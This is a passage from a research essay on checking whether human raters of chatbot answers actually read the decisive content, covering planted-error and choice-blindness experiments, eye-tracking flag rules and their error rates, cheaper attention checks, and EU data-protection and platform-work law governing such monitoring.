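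This method also works for some faults that gaze can't locate. Researchers can delete the warning about marble from one version of answer A, or make the answer's tone condescending, and see whether the labels change. The method's main weakness is that it only measures effects across groups of raters. A rater who judged both versions of a pair would notice the change, so the test doesn't show whether a particular label depended on the span.

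In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then introduced factual errors into one of them. Three human annotators compared the pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties and preferred the answer without planted errors in 76.8% of the rest. Across all pairs, they chose that answer about 63% of the time and the one with planted errors about 19% of the time.

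Findeis and colleagues wanted a benchmark for automated judges, so they didn't need labels on the same pairs without the errors. If annotators would have chosen each answer half the time without the errors, about 35% of the correct labels in the pairs that weren't ties depended on the errors. But the two answers also differed in other ways, so this estimate would be wrong if the researchers happened to put the errors into the weaker answers.

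*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that used single answers instead of pairs. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. Some saw a correct answer and others saw a version with a few altered details. For example, advice to water a snake plant sparingly was changed to watering it "every day", and the starting dose of a blood pressure drug was raised from 100 to 500 milligrams twice daily.

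The alterations hardly affected people's judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of the correct answers 3.78 and the false ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random correct answer would get a higher rating than a random false one about 55% of the time. Some screenshots also showed how confident the chatbot supposedly was. Showing high confidence instead of low raised the accuracy ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as being correct did.

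When the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the difference in trust between correct and false answers rose from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. People evidently cared about accuracy but couldn't judge it on their own. Raters who compare two answers may do better, because a contradiction between the answers can draw attention to an error. But many people don't know the right dose of a blood pressure drug, so reading the number more carefully won't help them tell whether it's correct.

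Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by changing the style and leaving the content alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to add a feature to an answer, such as flattery or a list, and then to rewrite the result without it. It compared the two rewritten versions, so that both carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority preferred the flattering version only about half the time, while language model judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. But people must usually have preferred lists, because reward models strongly favoured them and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs.

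Some of that preference is reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. It becomes a problem when it outweighs a serious error. A full test would therefore vary both the bleach sentence and the numbered steps. Labels that rest on safety should change when the bleach sentence changes and stay the same when only the layout does.

### Hiding the span until the rater looks at it

Another approach is to have the software blur the span until the rater looks at it. A rater who never uncovers the span can't have used it. Unlike an ordinary gaze record, this method also rules out parafoveal preview, in which raters pick up words near the ones they are looking at.

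The mouse-reveal display that de Langis and colleagues used does this for the whole text, but it can't show whether the uncovered words affected the choice. To test that, researchers would have to make the span unreadable for a random subset of raters and compare their labels with those of raters who could uncover it. Tomanek and colleagues did something similar when they withheld most of a newspaper article from half of their annotators.

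If only one sentence is blurred, raters will notice and may read it more carefully than usual, so the software should blur several harmless sentences too. The span also needs plenty of space around it, so that a tracking error doesn't uncover it when the rater is looking at the next line. The display has to respond quickly because a delay of 50 milliseconds would use up about a quarter of a typical fixation.

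### Swapping the chosen answer

Failure to notice a swap like those in Wu's experiment is called choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. According to Wu, people notice more, between 33 and 50%, when researchers reverse their answers to moral questions.

Wu spread four swaps across each rater's 20 comparisons and showed each swapped answer alone, without its identifying letter. Thirty-nine of the 50 raters missed all four. Some may have noticed more than they reported, since nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 experiment in which pupil measurements suggested that people can register a swap without mentioning it.

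Raters may miss a swap even if they read the answers properly. They may have trusted the page more than their memory, or been reluctant to complain. They may also have had little to remember about many of the pairs. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close, and raters who barely preferred one answer would have no strong reason to object to the other.

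The test would be more informative with a planted error. A rater who rejected answer B because of the bleach should object when the next page claims that they chose it. If they accept the claim and praise B's clear instructions, the bleach probably wasn't why they rejected it. But researchers shouldn't use the rater's later labels for training, because the test can change the preferences it is meant to examine. Wu notes that people who accept a swapped face tend to prefer that face in later choices.

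### An experiment that combines the evidence

Planted errors show whether a group's labels depend on the decisive span, gaze shows who looked at it, and a recall question shows who took it in. An experiment with all three could test whether gaze identifies the labels that depend on the content. It might work like this:

1. **Prepare the pairs.** Write eight pairs of short answers in two versions. In one version, a sentence in the more attractive answer contains a serious error. In the other, a harmless sentence of the same length replaces it. The sentence comes early in half the pairs and late in the other half. Add 16 ordinary pairs so that raters don't come to expect errors.
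2. **Assign the versions at random.** Each of 200 raters sees four pairs with the error, four with the harmless sentence and all 16 ordinary pairs.
3. **Record gaze.** Use a laboratory tracker and widely spaced lines, and check the calibration before every pair. Decide beforehand what counts as looking at the sentence, for example two fixations on it more than a second before the choice. That excludes looks that merely follow the decision.
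4. **Lock the label, then ask about the text.** After some pairs, remove both answers and ask what one of them recommended, such as what to do if any limescale is left. Ask about half of the test pairs and a few ordinary ones, so that raters can't predict which sentence will matter.
5. **Test background knowledge at the end.** Ask whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. Asking earlier would give the error away.

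Each version would get 800 labels, so the standard error for a difference in choices between versions would be about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because labels from the same rater resemble each other. Only 400 labels per version would come with a recall answer. If a tenth of those had a particular combination of gaze and recall, the standard error for that combination would be about 11 points, so rare combinations would need more raters.

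The table gives the most likely meaning of each outcome when the error is present.

| Looked at the error | Recalls it | Chose the sound answer | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rater took in the error and probably used it, but may have had another reason |
| Yes | Yes | No | The rater didn't recognise the error as serious or cared more about something else; the knowledge question helps to tell which |
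| Yes | No | Yes | The rater forgot the error after using it, or chose correctly for another reason |
| Yes | No | No | The rater's eyes reached the error, but the rater didn't take it in |
| No | Yes | Yes | The tracker probably missed the look, or the rater guessed the recall answer |
| No | Yes | No | As above, and the rater didn't recognise or weigh the error |
| No | No | Yes | The label is correct but probably rests on something else |
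| No | No | No | The rater probably never read the error and chose on other grounds |

The harmless versions show how strong the evidence in the first row is. Suppose that 85% of the raters who looked at and remembered the error chose the sound answer, compared with 35% of those who looked at and remembered the harmless sentence. Most of the correct labels in the first group would depend on the error. If the figures for raters who looked but didn't remember were 45% and 35%, looking alone would be weak evidence that a label depends on the error. These comparisons are less secure than the comparison of all raters, because a shocking sentence attracts more looks and is easier to remember, so the raters who noticed the error may differ from those who noticed the harmless sentence.

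Raters whom the tracker recorded as never looking at the sentence can be used to check the eye-tracking data. They should choose the sound answer equally often in both versions, because they can't respond to words they haven't read. If their choices change with the error, the tracker has missed some of their looks or the rule for counting a look is too strict.

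## Using gaze records to accept or flag labels

The simplest way to turn a gaze record into a decision is to flag a label when the rater spent too little time on the decisive span. If $d$ is the dwell time on the span and $T$ is a threshold, the rule is:

$$\text{flag the label if } d < T$$

A flag means that someone should look at the label again. The developer uses all other labels as they are.

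The analyst has to decide beforehand which looks count towards $d$. Looks in the last second before the choice shouldn't count, because the rater may already have decided. Hooge and colleagues cite a recommendation to drop fixations shorter than 50 milliseconds, on the assumption that their length doesn't depend on thinking about the text. If the area of interest is too small, the software misses looks at the span, and if it is too large, the software counts looks at the lines above and below. A larger area raises the recorded dwell times, so the threshold has to rise with it.

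$T$ should also depend on the length of the span and the rater's reading speed. It could be half the time the rater would normally need to read that many words. A rater who averages 200 milliseconds per word would need 1.2 seconds for the six words from "add" to "vinegar", so $T$ would be 0.6 seconds. For a rater who averages 400 milliseconds, $T$ would be 1.2 seconds. The reading speed should come from a separate test with comprehension questions, because raters who skimmed every answer would otherwise lower their own threshold.

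### Why a missing look counts for more

Not looking at the relevant text is stronger evidence against a label than looking at it is in the label's favour, because a rater who looked at the sentence about bleach may still have missed the danger or may already have decided on a label.

Even so, a short dwell time is sometimes harmless or uninformative:

- **Something else settled the choice.** A rater who stops reading a vegetarian recipe at "ground beef" doesn't need to see the mistake in step five.
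- **The recording is poor.** If the tracker lost the eye or the calibration drifted, the analyst should treat the dwell time as missing, not as zero.
- **The span is very short.** Readers can take in a word like "not" without fixating it.
- **The rater has seen the answer before.** Someone who remembers the bleach from an earlier pair may not read the sentence again.
- **The fault has no location.** The rule can't be applied to a missing warning or a condescending tone.

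### What the rule would do to 1,000 labels

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are ill-founded, meaning they don't rest on the content, and that the rule classifies 70% of each kind correctly. It flags 70 of the ill-founded labels and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 21% of the 340 flagged labels are ill-founded. Of the 660 accepted labels, 30 (about 5%) are ill-founded.

The result depends heavily on how common ill-founded labels are. *More than just noise*, a study of careless answers to questionnaires, found a rate of 11.33% and describes this as normal for student samples. The rate for preference labels could be much higher. If half of the labels were ill-founded, the same rule would flag 500 labels, 70% of them correctly.

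The 70% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the true figure for preference labels. An experiment with planted errors could replace it with a measurement of how often labels given after a short dwell time fail to reflect the error. The closest existing results are less encouraging, as the best models with gaze reached an AUROC of only about 0.56 when predicting comprehension of new texts. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, that corresponds to being right about 54% of the time on both well-founded and ill-founded labels. The rule would then flag 468 labels, of which only 54 would be ill-founded, hardly better than choosing labels at random. Those models had a harder task, though, because most of the readers who answered wrongly had at least read the text. Raters who never reach the decisive span should be easier to detect.

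The best threshold depends on how serious the mistakes are. The table keeps the 70% rule as its middle row and again assumes normal distributions with the same spread. It also assumes that a second look adds one unit of loss and always corrects an ill-founded label. The last three columns show the total loss if each ill-founded label that gets through adds 5, 10 or 20 units.

| Threshold | Ill-founded labels flagged | Sound labels flagged | Total cost at 5 units | At 10 units | At 20 units |
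|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Low | 36 | 72 | 428 | 748 | 1,388 |
| Middle | 70 | 270 | 490 | 640 | 940 |
| High | 92 | 585 | 717 | 757 | 837 |
| Second look at every label | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When ill-founded labels do little damage, only labels from raters who barely looked at the span are worth flagging. As the damage grows, it becomes worthwhile to raise the threshold and flag more labels. At the low threshold, a flag is stronger evidence than the absence of one. A flag raises the probability that a label is ill-founded from 10% to 33%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 7%.

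Developers should send flagged labels to a second rater rather than delete them. Under the 70% rule, deletion would discard 270 sound labels, and these wouldn't be a random sample, because many would come from fast readers or from pairs in which the better answer was obvious early on. Excluding trials because of where people looked has already misled researchers, as in the experiments on moral choices.

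Withholding pay because of a flag would be worse, since the rule would be wrong about four times in five. Other gig workers already face something similar. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing.

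### How well cheaper checks work

The best measurements of checks cheaper than eye-tracking come from questionnaires. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) had 357 Swiss conscripts watch a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and then rate his personality on 60 statements. One group answered honestly, another answered the last third of the questionnaire carelessly, and a third group answered all of it carelessly. The researchers told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught.

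The planted checks were three absurd statements, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". The consistency check measured whether each person gave similar answers to statements about the same trait. The last two columns show how many careless people each check caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the careful ones.

| Check | AUROC, last third careless | AUROC, all careless | Caught, last third careless | Caught, all careless |
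|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted statements | 0.66 | 0.76 | 35% | 47% |
| Response time | 0.68 | 0.87 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Consistency | 0.86 | 0.88 | Not reported | Not reported |
| All effective indirect checks combined | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69% | 73% |

If 100 of 1,000 people were fully careless, the combined checks would flag 118 people, 73 of them correctly. That is far better than the gaze rule with its assumed 70%. But response time has an advantage here because the careless groups were told to hurry. The checks also use 60 answers to assess each person, while the gaze rule assesses a single label.

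Pooling each rater's labels would make gaze checks more reliable too. Suppose the rule flags 30% of a careful rater's labels and 70% of a careless rater's. A developer who reviews every rater with at least 10 flags in 20 labels would then catch 98% of the careless raters and only 5% of the careful ones. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic, because a careful rater whose glasses interfere with the tracker will be flagged repeatedly. Pooling also can't show which labels are bad when a rater is careless only some of the time.

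**Planted checks** also produce false alarms. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites research by Curran and Hauser in which some people gave the "wrong" answer to such items even after reading them aloud. Planted checks and response times also flag some of the same people, since those who fail the checks are more likely to rush through a survey, according to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*. In preference labelling, obvious checks are too easy. The crowdworkers who passed Hosking and colleagues' attention check still missed most factual errors. A pair in which the more attractive answer contains a known error is a better test, although a rater who guesses will pass it half the time.

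**Comprehension questions** may be the best alternative to gaze. Their error rates on preference labels haven't been measured, but the OneStop recordings allow a rough estimate. Someone who hasn't read the decisive span and guesses among four options will fail 75% of the time. In OneStop, 19% of people who had just read the paragraph failed. If 100 of 1,000 raters haven't read the span, one question flags 75 of them and 169 of the others. That is more correct flags and fewer false ones than the 70% rule produces. Some of the 169 will have misunderstood the text, so their labels are worth checking too. However, people can often rule out implausible options without reading, and someone has to write the questions. Raters should see the question only after they have chosen, because it could reveal which sentence matters.

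**Repeated items** catch guessing. If the same pair appears again later with the answers in opposite positions, a rater who is guessing will contradict their first choice half the time. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will never contradict themselves, and a careful rater may change their mind about a close pair. Repeats are therefore better evidence of a rater's consistency than of the basis for any one label.

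**Written reasons** can be excellent evidence when they are specific and correct, but as Wu's swapped answers showed, people also give reasons unrelated to their choice. Reasons also take time to write, and a chatbot can produce a convincing one in seconds.

### What gaze adds to reading time

Labelling software can record response time, which can show without an eye tracker that a rater didn't read all of the text. In de Langis and colleagues' study, an average prompt and its two answers came to 356 words. Reading them all takes roughly 90 seconds at about four words a second. At that speed, a rater who chooses after 15 seconds has read at most about a sixth of the text.

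There is little evidence that gaze adds much to timing data. Gaze switches between images predicted people's confidence only slightly better than response time did, and gaze predicted comprehension only a little better than reading speed did. Neither result shows whether gaze could identify ill-founded labels that response time misses.

Gaze could still help with raters who take long enough to read both answers. Someone who spends 90 seconds on a pair may have read everything once, or read one answer twice and ignored the end of the other. To test how much this matters, researchers could plant an error in one answer and compare raters who spent the same total time on the pair. If those who looked at the error for longer are also more likely to reject the answer, gaze provides information that reading time doesn't. Otherwise, recording reading time would be enough.

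Developers can also get some information about where a rater looked without an eye tracker. The software could show one paragraph at a time and record how long each stays on the screen. This wouldn't show whether the rater looked at the bleach sentence, but it would show whether they opened the paragraph containing it.

### Raters who know about the check

People change where they look when they know their eyes are being tracked. In 2011, Evan Risko and Alan Kingstone left participants in a room with a swimsuit calendar on the wall, and those who thought an eye tracker was recording them looked at the calendar less. In a later experiment by Eleni Nasiopoulos and colleagues, the effect faded within ten minutes but returned when the researchers drew attention to the tracker. A labelling task that recalibrates before every pair would keep reminding raters of the tracker.

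This effect could be useful if it made people read more carefully. But a rater who is paid per label and knows the rule can more easily sweep their eyes along every line without trying to understand the text. There seems to be no published test of how many raters would do this or how well software could detect it. The known signs of mind wandering are too weak to identify it within a single sentence. Goldammer and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since their checks caught most of the careless participants even though they were trying to avoid detection. However, those participants had only one attempt, while a rater who works on a project for weeks can learn what triggers a flag.

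Gaze offers even less protection against raters who copy an AI system's verdict. A rater can read both answers in full, ask a chatbot which is better, and mark whatever it recommends. The gaze record would look perfect, but the label would not record a human preference. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33 to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model for a summarising task. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to get help, but chatbots have become much better and more widely used since then.

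Planted pairs could help here if people and language models tend to label them differently, as they do with flattering answers. A rater whose labels on such pairs consistently match the models' may be copying them, or may just like flattery. Developers would have to keep updating the pairs as the models changed.

### Cost and the people a tracker excludes

De Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking because eye tracking requires special hardware and in-person sessions, so it is hard to scale. They paid the equivalent of 30 cents per label. Suppose a laboratory session costs $60 an hour for the rater, an assistant and the room, and the rater judges 30 pairs in that time. Each label would cost $2, not including the tracker. For the same money, a developer could buy six ordinary labels for each pair. Extra labels average out random guesses but not a preference for long answers that raters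 share, so laboratory gaze records make more sense for auditing a small sample than for checking every label.

Good recordings also require selecting participants. For *ChartGaze* (2025), a dataset of people's gaze on charts, the researchers calibrated the tracker for each participant and began only when it lost no data. The average error was 0.42 degrees. A laboratory can be this strict with a few participants, but a labelling project would have to turn people away. Chang and colleagues dropped more than a quarter of their crowdworkers, partly because of poor recordings.

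If developers exclude everyone whose eyes are hard to track, the reward model learns only from the people who remain. Glasses and eyelid shape affect tracking, so this could disproportionately exclude older people and some ethnic groups. Blind raters who use a screen reader leave no gaze record. People with dyslexia can read a text properly and still have unusual eye movements. Developers should therefore let these raters take another check, such as comprehension questions, and not treat a missing or unusual record as a sign of carelessness.

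### Data protection

A gaze record can show whether someone is likely to have dyslexia, as well as whether they read a sentence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a gaze record that a developer can link to a rater is personal data. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated processing that evaluates a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, and a gaze check fits that description well.

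The law is less clear about whether gaze records are also biometric data. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mention eye tracking as a form of behavioural biometrics, but note that the GDPR's definition, unlike the AI Act's, covers only data that can identify a person uniquely. Dwell times on a sentence would rarely do that, so the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data probably don't apply to them. However, the GDPR also gives health data special protection, which would apply if the same record were used to infer dyslexia.

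The GDPR also requires developers to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. That makes it harder to justify filming raters' eyes if a comprehension question would work just as well. A developer that records gaze could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the dwell times and deleting the video.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly to include virtual spaces and to cover contractors as well as employees, so raters who work from home would normally be covered.

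Recording where a rater looked is probably legal under this article. According to the guidelines, the article doesn't prohibit an educational institution from using eye-tracking software to detect unauthorised material in online exams, because the software only follows the gaze and doesn't infer emotions. A rule that compares dwell time with a threshold is similar. If people wrote the whole rule by hand, it may not count as an AI system, although the software that estimates gaze from a webcam often would.

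However, under the same guidelines, an institution may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, and an employer may not measure employees' boredom unless a lack of concentration would be dangerous, for example around machinery. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, similarly lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers. Recording that a rater spent 0.3 seconds on the bleach sentence therefore carries much less legal risk for a developer than using AI to classify the rater as bored or inattentive. Fatigue is an exception, because the Act treats it as a physical state rather than an emotion.

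Developers couldn't easily rely on the safety exception either, even if they argued that better labels make a chatbot safer. The guidelines limit the exception to protecting life and health and say it should be interpreted narrowly. Even in the machinery example, the employer may not use the data to assess the employee's performance.

Software that predicts from gaze which answer a rater is about to choose raises another problem, because it could arguably be inferring an intention. The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but its ban mentions only emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both. The European Commission's guidelines don't settle such questions, because they are not binding and the final interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice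 (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

A gaze check that avoids the ban may still be a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers. The duties for such systems include risk management and human oversight. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

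### Rules for platform work

Many raters find work through online platforms, which the EU regulates separately. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, and most of its rules on automated monitoring also protect the self-employed.

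Article 7 forbids these platforms from using such systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". This ban is broader than the one in the AI Act because it applies whether or not the data is biometric or the software counts as AI. A score for mind wandering would probably be illegal, while a plain dwell time might not be. The article also forbids inferring a disability or state of health, and collecting data while the person isn't working or offering to work, such as by leaving a webcam recording during a break.

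Platforms must assess the effects on data protection and ask workers for their views. They must also tell workers in writing what they monitor and why. If an automated system supports decisions about pay or access to work, workers are entitled to know its main parameters and their relative importance. This disclosure is fair to raters, but they can also learn from it how to get past a gaze check.

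Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons for doing so or for refusing to pay. Looking too briefly at a line of the response would be a poor reason if four out of five flagged labels were sound. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), so raters in most of the EU can't yet count on these protections in full.
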